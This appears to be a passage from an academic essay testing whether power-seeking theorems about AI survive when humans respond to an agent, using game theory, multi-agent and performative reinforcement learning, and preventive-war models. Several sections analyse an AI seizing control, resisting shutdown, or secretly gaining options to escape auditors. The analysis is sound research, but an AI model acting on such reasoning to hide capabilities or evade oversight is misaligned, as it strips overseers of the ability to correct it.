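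Suppose mutual cooperation yields 3 per round, mutual defection 1, defecting against a cooperator 5, and cooperating with a defector 0, with a discount factor of 0.9. Starting from the friendly state, constant cooperation is worth 3/(1 − 0.9), or 30. Constant defection yields 5 once and 1 thereafter, for a discounted total of 14. Alternating between defection and cooperation is worth 5/(1 − 0.81), or about 26.3. A lone optimiser, with no concept of another player, therefore cooperates. If the modeller leaves the last move out of the state and treats the partner as cooperating at some fixed rate, the optimiser defects instead, because defecting yields more in any single round.

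Zhu and Lin prove the general result that if the other players remember at most the last K steps, adding K steps of history to the state gives an MDP, and the agent has a best response that uses no more memory than the other players do. If their memories differ in length, K is the length of the longest.

Writing other people into the environment can make the model very large. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has four combinations of moves per round, so a partner who remembers ten rounds requires 4¹⁰ histories, or more than a million. If people have unlimited memory, the state must include everything that has ever happened. Zhu and Lin note that this is trivially an MDP, but no state in it ever recurs. The agent therefore can't stay in any state forever, so the model has none of the states that Corollary 6.14 compares.

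Once each state includes even a short record of recent events, "most goals" in the theorems covers goals about what people remember as well as goals about where the agent ends up. Thorstad's objection that the results depend on how finely the modeller divides up the states applies here too, because the division now depends partly on what people remember.

### People the agent doesn't know

The formula also assumes that the agent knows h. Suppose that half of all guards stop every attempt to enter the far wing and the other half never stop anyone. Averaging them into one guard with q = 1/2 gives wrong answers once there is a second encounter. An agent that tries twice gets through both times with probability 1/4 if it faces the averaged guard, but with probability 1/2 if it faces a real one, because a guard who lets it through once will do so again. Zhu and Lin prove that such averaging is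 harmless when memoryless opponents play the same one-state game over and over, but not in stochastic games in general.

A better model adds the agent's beliefs to the state, which then consists of a physical situation and a probability for each kind of guard. The agent updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every observation. This is a Bayes-adaptive MDP, an approach that *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits to Duff in 2002. The agent may not know how the world responds to its actions, but it knows how each possible observation would change its beliefs, so the enlarged problem has known transition probabilities.

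An agent that is unsure how the guard will behave can gain POWER by finding out before it acts. If it must choose immediately and wants the most POWER, it should settle, since the average q of 1/2 exceeds 1/3. If it can first watch the guard deal with somebody else, and loses nothing by waiting, it will try for the far wing only when the guard is lenient and settle otherwise. Its expected POWER is then 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 2/3, or about 0.71, compared with 0.67 for settling at once.

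Murphy describes finding exact solutions to Bayes-adaptive MDPs as computationally intractable, though approximations exist. Bayes-adaptive MDPs are still MDPs, but Turner and colleagues' theorems don't automatically apply to them, because the theorems cover MDPs with finitely many states and there are infinitely many possible degrees of belief.

A guard may also have beliefs about the agent. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) introduces interactive partially observable MDPs to model this. In a partially observable MDP, the agent sees only imperfect evidence of the state, so it maintains a probability distribution over possible states. In the interactive version, the distribution also covers models of other agents, including their preferences and beliefs.

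A game about a tiger shows what an agent loses by treating another player as part of the environment. One door hides the tiger and another hides a prize. The reward is 10 for opening the prize door, -100 for opening the tiger's door, and -1 for listening. Each time the agent listens, it hears a growl from the tiger's side with probability 0.85. If a second player opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side. The version that folds this player into the environment treats them as noise that opens a door on 20% of turns.

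After two growls from the left, an agent playing alone is 97% sure that the tiger is there, and opening the other door is worth about 6.7. When the other player is folded in as noise, the tiger may have moved between growls, so the agent is only 95% sure and opening that door is worth about 4.8. More seriously, as Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi point out, the agent in the folded model cannot revise its view of the other player. After a hundred turns in which no door has opened, it still expects one to open one turn in five on average.

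Modelling the other player explicitly solves this, but the other player may be modelling the agent in turn, including the agent's model of the other player, and so on without end. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop this regress at a finite level. The agent at the lowest level treats everyone else as noise, which brings back the fixed-environment assumption. With M models at each of l levels, the agent has to solve on the order of Mˡ partially observable problems. The problem is PSPACE-hard for a finite number of steps, meaning that no efficient solution is known, and undecidable for an unlimited number, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. Even an agent that reasons at a high level may be unable to predict an opponent who reasons one level deeper.

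The framework also keeps part of the original restriction. Its agents can't directly alter each other's beliefs, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare to ruling out "mind control". They also can't directly observe each other's models, so they learn about each other only from what happens in the environment. As defined, the framework therefore can't represent an overseer who reads a machine's policy before switching it on.

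### When everybody is learning

Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn at once in a shared environment, encountered the limits of folding in long ago. In independent learning, the field's simplest method, each agent treats every other agent as part of the environment (*Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, 2021). Each learner in effect applies the folding formula to the others without knowing their h, which changes as they learn.

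In the door example, suppose the person on the other side learns to stand clear and now leans on the door 10% of the time instead of 30%. The door then opens on 81% of pushes instead of 63%, although the hinges are the same. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) notes that the environment may be stationary in principle and still appear to shift, because each agent sees only the combined effect of the environment and everyone else's current policy.

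This undermines the guarantees of single-agent learning. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action, provably finds the optimal values in a fixed MDP if it tries every action in every state often enough. Garrido-Merchán explains that when the other agents are learning too, the optimal values keep changing and the proof fails. In matching pennies, a player who notices that the opponent favours heads will adjust, the opponent will adjust in response, and neither has any reason to stop. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes this as a cycle of adaptation that may never end. In practice, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports, independent learners can perform satisfactorily despite having no general guarantee of convergence. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues note that single-agent methods are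 enough if the other agents have stopped learning.

Independent learners can also converge on the wrong policies. Garrido-Merchán gives a game in which two agents receive the same payoff, which depends on both their choices.

| | Partner picks A | Partner picks B | Partner picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent picks A** | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| **Agent picks B** | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| **Agent picks C** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

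Early in training, the partner is still exploring and picks each action a third of the time. If the agent treats this partner as a fixed part of its environment, A is worth −3.33 on average, B −4.67, and C 1.33. The agent therefore picks C, and the partner does too by the same reasoning. Once both are playing C, neither can gain by changing alone, so they collect 4 when they could have had 10. The agent's calculation would have stayed correct if the partner had kept choosing at random, but the partner did so only while it was exploring.

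Researchers have several ways of dealing with other agents whose behaviour changes. One is to train each agent with an evaluator that sees every agent's actions, so that changes in the others' behaviour no longer look like changes in the world. Another is to model the others explicitly. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues rank the approaches by sophistication, from ignoring the problem, through forgetting old data, to theory of mind, in which an agent reasons about how others are reasoning about it.

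In principle, a fixed environment can include even people who learn, because their behavior depends on their past experience. Zhu and Lin treat a strategy that evolves with experience as a single fixed strategy over complete histories. If the agent knew exactly how the people around it learn, it could include everything they have learned from in the state and recover an MDP, though an enormous one. This doesn't help with people who respond to the agent's policy before it has acted, because there is no history yet to include.

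## When an extra option leaves an agent worse off

People can respond to what a machine is able to do before it does anything. Their response can leave the machine worse off for having an extra option, which never happens to an ideal agent acting alone. An invented game with two moves can show this.

### A game of trust

A human chooses whether to trust an AI or restrict it. A restricted AI has no further choice to make. A trusted AI either restrains itself or seizes control, and the human can't undo a seizure.

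| Human's choice | AI's choice | AI's payoff | Human's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Restrain | 3 | 3 |
| Trust | Seize | 5 | 0 |
| Restrict | (none) | 1 | 1 |

Suppose first that the AI has no means of seizing control. The human gets a payoff of 3 from trusting it and 1 from restricting it, so the human trusts it and the AI also gets 3.

Now the AI also has the option to seize control. To solve this game, we work backwards from the last move. A trusted AI would seize control, because that gives it 5 rather than 3. The human foresees this and restricts the AI, because restricting gives the human 1 and trusting would give 0. The AI gets 1 instead of 3, so having the option leaves it 2 worse off, even though it never gets a chance to use it. The human also loses 2. The AI would get 3 again if it could bind itself to restraint before the human chose. A promise alone would not help, because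 a trusted AI would have the same reason to break it.

Unlike the stag hunt, the trust game has only one equilibrium outcome. If the human trusts with any positive probability, the AI's best response is to seize, and the human's best response to that is to restrict. So in every Nash equilibrium, the human restricts and the AI gets 1.

Treating this human as part of a fixed environment hides the loss. If the human trusts the AI with a fixed probability h, the AI expects 3h + (1 − h) without the option and 5h + (1 − h) with it, so the option is worth 2h, which can't be negative. That is correct for any given h, but h depends on the option: it is 1 when the AI lacks the option and 0 when the AI has it.

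The change from 3 to 1 has two parts. If the human goes on trusting, the option raises the AI's payoff from 3 to 5. The human's response then lowers it from 5 to 1. In the notation used earlier, where r(A) and r(B) are the other side's responses to the smaller and the larger menu, the value of the added options is

[max over B of u(x, r(A)) − max over A of u(x, r(A))] + [max over B of u(x, r(B)) − max over B of u(x, r(A))].

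The first bracket is the value of the options if nobody responds to them, which is never negative, by the larger-menu argument. The second is the effect of the response, which is zero in an MDP but can be positive or negative in a game.

An extra option can also leave an agent better off by changing how others respond to it. Suppose a trusted AI can only sit idle, which gives it a payoff of 2 and the human 0.5. The human prefers to restrict the AI, which then gets 1. If the AI gains the option of useful work, which gives each of them 3, the human trusts it and its payoff rises from 1 to 3. With the human's behaviour fixed at "restrict", the new option would look worthless, so lone-agent reasoning can undervalue an option as well as overvalue it.

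### The same loss in POWER

The AI in the trust game has one known goal, whereas POWER averages over many goals. With the uniform rewards used earlier, an AI that can settle permanently in either of two harmless outcomes has a POWER of 2/3. Adding a third outcome, which harms people, would raise a lone agent's POWER to 3/4.

The example now includes a human who knows which outcomes the AI can reach but doesn't know its goal. The human gains 1 if the AI ends up in a harmless outcome and loses 3 if it ends up in the harmful one. The human can instead confine the AI to a single harmless outcome, which gives a payoff of 0 after accounting for the effort of confinement.

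When both available outcomes are harmless, leaving the AI free is worth 1 to the human, who does so. When there are three outcomes, each is equally likely to be the AI's favourite, so leaving it free is worth

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−3) = −1/3.

The human instead confines the AI to one outcome, chosen without knowing the AI's goal, so the AI's POWER is 1/2. The third outcome would have added 1/12 to its POWER if the human had not responded, but the response subtracts 1/4, leaving its POWER 1/6 lower than it was with two outcomes.

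The two-thirds of AIs that would never have chosen the harmful outcome lose the most, with their average reward falling from 3/4 to 9/16. For the third that would have chosen it, the average falls from 1/2 to 3/8. The human can't tell the two groups apart and treats them alike.

Changing the number of harmless outcomes can reverse the result. With n harmless outcomes and one harmful one, leaving the AI free is worth (n − 3)/(n + 1) to the human, which is positive when n is at least 4. An AI with four harmless outcomes therefore keeps its freedom when the harmful one becomes available, and its POWER rises from 4/5 to 5/6, just as a lone agent's would. Thorstad's objection about counting states applies here in a new form, because a human who divided the harmless outcomes more finely would decide that the same AI was safe to leave free.

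### Responding to the menu and responding to the act

The guard at the far wing also responded to the agent, but the extra option of trying for that wing could not leave the agent worse off. The guard punished the attempt, so however strict the guard was, the agent could still settle in the near wing and have a POWER of 2/3. In the trust game, the human responds to the AI's ability to seize control, and nothing the AI does afterwards can prevent that response.

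In the trust game, the human responds to the AI's options rather than waiting to see what it does, because a seizure is irreversible. Suppose instead that the human can block a seizure after it has begun, with probability b, and that a blocked attempt leaves both sides with 1. A trusted AI that tries to seize control then expects 5(1 − b) + b, or 5 − 4b. If b is above 1/2, this is less than the 3 it gets from restraint, so the AI restrains itself, the human trusts it, and having the option doesn't leave it worse off. If b is below 1/2, the AI would try to seize control, the human would expect only b from trusting it, and the human does better by restricting it.

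The extra option therefore hurts the AI only when people have to act early. People also worry most about this situation with advanced AI, because they fear they would get no second chance to correct a mistake.

### Options that nobody else can see

A human can respond only to a menu that they can see or guess. Game theorists have studied the corresponding question about information. Extra information can't hurt an ideal lone agent, but they have long known that a player who learns more, while everyone else's information stays the same, may get less in equilibrium. In *The Positive Value of Information*, Neyman (1991) objected that this compares the equilibria of two different games. He argued that both situations should be embedded in a single larger game, and proved that the player with better information can't be worse off at equilibrium in that game. This suggests that information does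 harm when the others know you have it and adjust to that.

A player who learns more also has more strategies. Someone who bets on a hidden coin has two, heads or tails. Someone who sees the coin first has four, because they can choose either bet for each side they might see. *Ability and Knowledge* (Gossner, 2010) proves the converse. If some players have more strategies in one game than in another, one can always construct two games of incomplete information, with the same strategies and payoffs as the original pair, in which those players have more strategies because they know more. Having more strategies is therefore formally equivalent to knowing more, which is a reason to expect Neyman's distinction to matter for options as well.

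In the trust game, an AI can be worse off because the human thinks it might have an option that it lacks. Suppose the human faces an AI drawn from a population in which a fraction m can seize control, and can't tell which ones they are. Trusting is worth 3(1 − m) to the human, who therefore trusts if m is below 2/3. If half of the AIs can seize control, the human trusts them all, and those that can seize control get 5 while the rest get 3. If four-fifths can, the human restricts them all and every AI gets 1. Within each population, the AIs that can seize control do at least as well as those that can't, which is the kind of comparison Neyman recommends. But an AI that can't seize control gets 3 in the first population and only 1 in the second, even though its own options are the same in both, because the human thinks it is more likely to be able to seize control in the second.

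The relevant comparison depends on how an AI acquires its options. If it can acquire the means of seizing control only where the human can see, it should decline, because declining is worth 3 and acquiring is worth 1. If it can acquire them secretly and without giving anything up, doing so never lowers its payoff and may raise it, so it has no reason to decline. The human knows this and restricts every AI, so they all get 1.

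Suppose acquiring the secret option reduces the AI's payoff by 0.2. In equilibrium, two-thirds of the AIs acquire it, the human trusts one time in ten, and an AI's average payoff is 1.2 whether or not it acquires the option. Secrecy makes gaining power rational for each AI, but most of the benefit disappears because everyone expects AIs to do so.

### Preventive war as a commitment problem

States face versions of the trust game when some grow faster than others. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight at all, since war is destructive and there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer. One reason they may fail to reach a settlement is a commitment problem, in which one side would later have an incentive to break it.

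Preventive war is Fearon's main example. A state that is growing stronger would like to promise its neighbour that it won't exploit its future strength. Nobody can enforce the promise, so the neighbour may prefer to fight while it can still win. This can happen even when both states know each other's strength and motives and would rather avoid the costs of fighting. The neighbour need not expect a later attack. In Fearon's words, "it fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger.

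*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a version of the model that uses invented numbers to illustrate what growth is worth to the rising state. Two states divide an income of 1 in every round, and a discount factor of 0.9 makes the whole stream worth 10. The declining state starts with everything and makes the offers. War destroys a fifth of the stream, and the winner takes the remaining 8. The rising state would win a war today with probability 0.3, so fighting now is worth 2.4 to it and 5.6 to the declining state.

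| Rising state's chance of winning from round two | Declining state's best payoff from peace | What happens | Rising state's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (no growth) | 7.6 | peace | 2.4 |
| 0.6 | 5.68 | peace | 4.32 |
| 0.7 | 4.96 | war in round one | 2.4 |

If the rising state's chance of winning will rise to 0.6, it can take nothing in the first round and then collect 0.48 in every later round, the minimum that keeps it from fighting. The declining state keeps 5.68 and slightly prefers peace. If the chance will rise to 0.7, the declining state can keep at most 4.96 in peace, so it attacks at once and the rising state gets 2.4. Growth helps the rising state up to a chance of about 0.61, but slightly more growth makes it lose nearly half of what it would have had.

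Powell's general condition is that the inability to commit leads to fighting when power shifts from one round to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, the amount left over after each side has received what it could secure by fighting. For very patient states in this model, the probability of victory has to rise by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the fraction that war destroys. The less war destroys, the less a rival has to grow for stopping it now to be worthwhile. With d at a fifth, the threshold is 0.25. If war destroyed only a twentieth, a rise of about 0.05 would be enough.

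Fearon notes that a rising state that understands this may want to transfer away or limit the sources of its new strength to avoid an attack. He interprets the old diplomatic practice of "compensation" this way. States that gained territory were expected to let others gain some too. A lone agent would have no such reason to give up resources.

The historical evidence for the mechanism is only suggestive. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon himself is more cautious about 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian power and took greater risks because of it, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so it is hard to argue that the preventive motive alone caused the war.

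### Goldstein's argument about AI and humanity

The philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) applies this theory in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* to AI systems with roughly human-level power, goals that conflict with ours, and the ability to reason strategically. Humans would be the declining power. Goldstein expects the AI systems to grow stronger because developers keep adding data and computing power, which sometimes produces new abilities suddenly, and because AI systems will increasingly help to improve AI systems. Humans can foresee this, so they can't rely on any bargain they strike with the AI systems today. Humans may attack first, or the AI systems may anticipate that and attack before humans do.

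In his view, two of the most likely disputes, whether AI systems may improve themselves and whether humans may keep an off-switch, would be especially hard to settle because each is over a source of power. A machine that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker in every later negotiation. Fearon gives a human precedent. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, largely because the Finns thought he would use the advantage to press for more. The two countries then fought a war that, on Fearon's reading, neither had wanted.

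Goldstein cites instrumental convergence as a reason to expect that AI systems would want to improve themselves and would resist being switched off. But in the bargaining model he later uses, gaining power can provoke an attack, and an AI that foresees the attack has a reason to forgo the power. So he can't simply take the conclusion of the lone-agent argument and add humans who respond. He could answer that much of the growth in an AI's power isn't up to the AI, since developers buy the computing power. That is fair, but it makes humans an unusual declining power, because they are paying for their rival's rise and could in principle stop.

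Goldstein's claim that no obvious compromise is possible over self-improvement also seems too strong. He argues that permitting limited self-improvement permits a limited shift in power, but limited shifts are the kind that rational states can bargain over. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which states bargain over territory that is itself a source of strength. If each small concession changes the odds of victory only slightly, they never fight. Goldstein cites the same result, which is why he emphasizes sudden jumps in ability. His argument therefore depends heavily on how smoothly AI capabilities grow. Peace in that model is still uncomfortable for the side making the concessions, because the stronger side keeps demanding as much as the other will give up without a fight.

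The outcome also depends on what humans can observe. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment, which a state can decide against. In their model, if rivals can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace prevails. If the investment can stay hidden, states are tempted to present their rivals with a fait accompli, and the rivals may strike without conclusive evidence. The trust game with visible and secret options had the same pattern. This pattern supports Goldstein's proposal to measure AI capabilities better, though for a slightly different reason. He wants both sides to agree about who would win, whereas here measurement would deter an AI from gaining dangerous abilities.

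Humans also have options between trusting an AI fully and attacking it. *Hedging for Better Bets* presents a model in which a declining state doesn't know whether a rising state's goals conflict with its own. Limited containment gives a hostile rising state less reason to fake cooperation, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions, and this evidence is enough to prevent war even when the shift in power is large. Preventive war is then rational only against a state whose goals are known to be incompatible. Goldstein defines the systems he discusses as having conflicting goals, but people dealing with a real AI would probably be unsure of its goals and might learn something about them by partially restricting it.

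Goldstein limits his argument to AI systems of roughly human-level power. He writes that strategic models of conflict do not apply to humans stepping on anthills.

### How much depends on the agent being alone

For an ideal agent, the claim that keeping options open is *always* good depends entirely on the assumption that nobody responds to which options the agent has. This fixed-environment assumption removes the second bracket in the formula above. Once people can respond, an extra option is worth having only if its direct benefit exceeds what the agent loses from their response. It often will, as in the case with four harmless outcomes. The loss can't be larger than the amount by which people can change the AI's payoff, so an AI that people can hardly affect loses little by alarming them.

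A defender of the lone-agent argument could reply that the AI in the trust game never had a larger menu. After the human restricts it, the AI can neither seize control nor get 3, so its real menu shrank. This way of counting options is valid. One can even write the game as an MDP with one starting state for an AI that can seize control and another for an AI that can't. The first state has fewer options once the human's response is included, so the larger-menu argument then holds without exception.

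However, the result no longer supports the predictions people wanted from it. Omohundro argued that a robot would want more matter and energy because these would let it do more things. But if a menu means what the AI can do after everyone has responded, we can't tell whether more matter and energy enlarge the menu without first using game theory to work out how people will respond.

The lone-agent argument applies to the last move of the trust game. Once the human has trusted the AI, nobody is left to respond to it, and it does better by seizing control. The human can follow the same argument and therefore restricts the AI.

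## When people respond to an agent's policy or goals

In the trust game, the human knows the AI's payoffs and so can work out what the AI would do if trusted. Overseers of a real AI have to rely on other evidence. They can watch what it does, test how it would behave in situations that haven't come up yet, or try to find out its goals. Whether the power-seeking theorems still apply depends on whether people respond to the AI's actions, its policy, or its goals.

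People respond to an agent's moves when they react to something that has already happened, as the guard does when the agent tries to enter the far wing. If the state records what they have seen, the folding formula turns their behaviour into transition probabilities, giving an ordinary MDP. People respond to an agent's policy when they take account of what it would do in states it hasn't reached, for example by predicting its behaviour, testing it before release, or reading its code. They respond to its goals when they treat two agents differently because the agents have different goals, even if both would follow the same policy. An MDP over observed states can't represent a response to policies or to goals.

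Software can respond directly to an agent's policy. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes environments that store a copy of the agent and use it to compute what the agent would do after a different history, such as one in which every reward so far had been 0. The result can affect what happens to the real agent, even though that history never took place.

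### Environments that depend on the policy

When people respond to an agent's policy, the transition probabilities become T(s′ | s, a; π), where π is the agent's whole policy. Each policy then has its own MDP, M(π), so an agent that changes its policy also changes its environment.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) uses self-driving cars as an example. Suppose a company tests a car by choosing at random each day whether it drives carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which, so they treat it the same either way. Journeys take longer on careful days, but the fall in accidents presumably outweighs this. The company then sells large numbers of cars that always drive carefully. Other drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks and start cutting in front of them, as real drivers have reportedly done to timid self-driving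 cars. Journeys now take much longer than in the experiment, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The experiment measured the effect of driving carefully on a particular day, but not the effect of being known to drive carefully.

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two senses in which a policy can be best in such an environment. Write V(π′; π) for the value of running policy π′ in the environment that policy π brings about. A policy π is performatively stable if

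V(π; π) ≥ V(π′; π) for every policy π′,

which means that it is optimal in the environment it induces. It is performatively optimal if

V(π; π) ≥ V(π′; π′) for every policy π′,

which means that no other policy does better once each policy's effect on the environment is counted.

The trust game shows the difference. Suppose the human reads the AI's policy before deciding whether to trust it, and the AI can't randomise. The table gives the AI's payoff.

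| | Human has read "restrain" and trusts | Human has read "seize" and restricts |
|---|---|---|
| **AI runs "restrain"** | 3 | 1 |
| **AI runs "seize"** | 5 | 1 |

A policy is stable if the AI couldn't get a higher payoff in the same column by switching to another. Seizing is stable, because a restricted AI gets 1 whatever its policy. Restraint isn't stable, because an AI that the human already trusts would get more by seizing. Restraint is the performatively optimal policy, because it gets the AI 3 in the first column, while seizing gets it 1 in the second. However, the AI gets the 3 only if something holds it to the policy that the human read.

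Stable and optimal policies can also differ when nobody is restricting anybody. In an example from Mandal and colleagues, an agent repeatedly chooses between actions a and b, and θ is the proportion of the time that it chooses a. The reward is 1/2 − εθ for a and 1/2 + εθ for b. Always choosing b is stable and gives a reward of 1/2 per round. If ε is 0.2, choosing a a quarter of the time lowers the reward for a to 0.45 but raises the reward for b to 0.55, so the agent averages 0.525. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, note that stability is in general neither necessary nor sufficient for performative optimality.

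Most researchers in this field have nevertheless aimed at stable policies, because ordinary training methods can find them. In repeated retraining, a developer finds the best policy for the current environment, deploys it, lets people adjust, and finds the best policy for the new environment. If this process converges, the final policy is stable by definition. Mandal and colleagues prove that it converges if small changes in behaviour cause only small changes in the environment and the training objective includes a large enough penalty for concentrating on a few states and actions.

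The proof can require a very large penalty. In a world with ten states and a discount factor of 0.9, where the rewards and transition probabilities change by at most a hundredth as much as the agent's behaviour does, the formula requires a penalty weight of about two million, which would far outweigh any reward between 0 and 1. Retraining may well converge with a much smaller penalty, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Chen and Huang present what they describe as the first algorithm that provably reaches a performatively optimal policy in polynomial time. They also need a penalty that outweighs the environment's sensitivity to the policy.

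People may also respond abruptly, as when an overseer trusts a machine up to some threshold and switches it off beyond that. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) allows arbitrarily abrupt responses and lets the agent draw a policy at random from a mixture at the start of each episode. A simple learning rule then always reaches local stability, where no small change to the agent's behaviour would help it in the environments it has been facing. Full stability, where no change of policy would help in those environments, may be impossible.

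In a small version of Mandal's counterexample, the agent chooses action 1 or action 2 at each of two stages. In one world, action 1 is safe and action 2 is fatal, and in the other the reverse is true. The environment responds to each policy with the world in which the agent would survive less often under that policy. Suppose the agent chooses almost evenly at each stage, slightly favouring action 1 in half of its episodes and action 2 in the rest. It then faces each world half the time and survives about a quarter of the time. Changing its action at only one stage would gain it almost nothing. Choosing action 1 at both stages would let it survive half the time against the same mix of worlds, so the mixture isn't fully stable. But if the agent adopted that policy, the environment would respond by making action 1 fatal. Mandal proves that no mixture of policies avoids this problem.

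The problem is smaller when people's responses can change the environment only slightly. If their responses move the transition probabilities from any state and action by a total of at most ε from some fixed baseline, another learning rule comes within γε/(1 − γ)³ of full stability, where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.001, this bound is 0.9 out of a maximum total reward of 10. Even a slight influence can therefore matter to a patient agent, because the influence applies at every step.

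### Learning when someone predicts the policy

Bell and colleagues call their environments Newcomblike after Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. A player can take only an opaque box, or take both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if they expected the player to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. The argument for taking both is that, whatever the opaque box already contains, the player gets $1,000 more than by taking it alone. This argument holds the contents fixed while the player's choice varies, just as the larger-menu argument holds the environment fixed.

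In the version that Bell and colleagues study, the opaque box contains 10 with probability p, where p is the probability that the agent's policy takes only that box. The transparent box always contains 5. Under any fixed policy, taking both boxes is worth 5 more than taking one. The policy as a whole earns

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p,

so the optimal policy always takes one box and earns 10.

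A problem with a predictor can still fit the MDP framework. In the more common version, the predictor guesses the action itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise in a way the predictor fails to anticipate. If the guess is right 90% of the time, taking one box is worth 9 and taking both is worth 6. These values depend only on the action, so the problem is an ordinary MDP and a lone optimiser takes one box. Bell and colleagues consider their version more realistic for AI, because a program can choose pseudo-randomly and anyone with its source code can know the probabilities.

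They then ask what standard reinforcement learning does in these environments. They consider agents that estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the actions with the highest estimates, and whose estimates eventually become accurate if their policy settles. If such an agent settles on a policy and keeps exploring, every action the policy takes must be the best available given that policy. Otherwise the agent would discover that another action yields more reward and move away from the policy. Philosophers call such a policy ratifiable, and a policy that is ratifiable in every state is also performatively stable.

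In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. A learner of this kind can therefore settle only on that policy, which earns 5, although taking one box would earn 10. Even if power-seeking theorems about optimal policies are true of the environment, they may then be little help in predicting which policy training produces.

Some learners never converge. In a puzzle called Death in Damascus, a traveller chooses between two cities, and Death, who can predict the traveller's policy, waits in one of them. If surviving is worth 10 and dying 0, always choosing the same city earns 0, while choosing evenly at random earns 5 on average. Choosing evenly is both the optimal policy and the only ratifiable one. But a learner that picks the action it currently rates highest, except when exploring, never chooses evenly once exploration becomes rare, so it can't converge. Bell and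 colleagues construct another problem in which even a learner that gradually shifts towards better actions almost surely fails to converge, although a ratifiable policy exists. They also simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the learner's probabilities, with 1 for a win and −10 for a loss. One type of learner kept cycling between the three moves, and each cycle took longer than the last.

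Here the traveller has to randomise, which is never necessary in an MDP such as the slippery corridor. An agent also can't work out its best action in each state from the values of later states, as it could in an MDP, because a change of plan in one state can change the transition probabilities everywhere. Bell and colleagues don't assume that the people who respond are rational, so their results also cover drivers who misjudge the risk of a crash. The researchers think most real situations are only partly like this, since most of a car's surroundings respond to what it does rather than to its policy.

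### What survives of the permutation argument

The permutation argument survives if people respond to the policy alone. Let g(π) be the visit distribution that the agent gets from running π in M(π), the environment that π itself brings about, and let G be the set of these distributions for all policies. G is the agent's menu after people have responded. As in an MDP, the best policy for rewards r is worth

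max over g in G of g · r.

The goal affects r but not G, so swapping the rewards doesn't change G. One can then divide G into sets of options, such as those that end in shutdown and those that don't, and compare the sets using the same chain of inequalities as before. The lemmas behind Turner and colleagues' theorems already allow this, because they apply to any finite sets of vectors, whether or not the vectors come from an MDP.

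The lemmas cover finite sets, but there are infinitely many randomised policies. One can ignore these in an MDP, but in Death in Damascus the optimal policy is randomised. The chain of inequalities still holds for infinite sets if each set of options has a best member under every goal. Bell and colleagues show that an optimal policy exists whenever the transition probabilities and rewards vary continuously with the policy. If they vary discontinuously, there may be no optimal policy, because for every policy there may be a better one.

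The rewards must also stay the same when the policy changes. Mandal and colleagues' two-action example doesn't meet this condition, because choosing action *a* more often changes the rewards for both actions.

Suppose inspectors examine the machine that can settle in a red room, settle in a blue room, or let itself be switched off. They switch it off if its policy would make it resist shutdown and otherwise leave it alone. A compliant policy can still reach either room, and a policy of resistance leads only to being off, so the possible outcomes are the same as without inspections. As before, staying on is best for four of the six assignments of rewards. This remains true if the inspectors later switch off a random tenth of compliant machines, because a 90% chance of a preferred room is still better than certain shutdown.

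The theorem's conclusion about where the machine prefers to end up therefore still holds. But Turner and colleagues also wrote that agents maximising average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". Here every machine that prefers a room does best by complying with shutdown, because that is how it gets into the room. The permutation argument gives no reason to expect resistance once people can read the policy and hold the machine to it.

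Results that compare the POWER of two states are harder to extend to this case, because POWER assumes that an agent in a given state can still choose the best policy from that state onward. If people responded to the agent's policy at the start, the agent can't switch policies partway through and have them respond again. The only comparison that remains valid is between whole policies, before anyone has responded.

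All of this assumes that something holds the agent to its policy. Suppose instead that the human knows the AI's goals, but a trusted AI can change its policy after the human has decided. The policy the human read is then no guide to what the AI will do, so the human has to respond to its goals. The human will trust an AI that prefers restraint to seizing control, because it will restrain itself, but will restrict an AI with those two rewards swapped, because it would seize control. Only the first AI can reach the outcome in which it is trusted and restrains itself. The menu of reachable outcomes therefore depends on the AI's goals, which the permutation argument rules out.

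### An audit that depends on goals

An invented example shows how much difference it can make when people respond to an AI's goals. An AI can settle permanently in outcome A, which is harmless, or outcome B, which is harmful. Its rewards are uniform, as in the earlier examples. Before it acts, auditors examine its goals. If it prefers B, with probability d they detect this and confine it to A.

Half of all AIs prefer A. The audit makes no difference to them, and the larger of two uniform rewards averages 2/3. The other half prefer B and also get 2/3 on average if the audit misses them. If it catches them, they get the smaller of their two rewards, which averages 1/3. So

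POWER = 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × [(1 − d) × 2/3 + d × 1/3] = 2/3 − d/6.

| Detection probability d | POWER | Share of AIs that end in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 1/2 |
| 1/4 | 0.625 | 3/8 |
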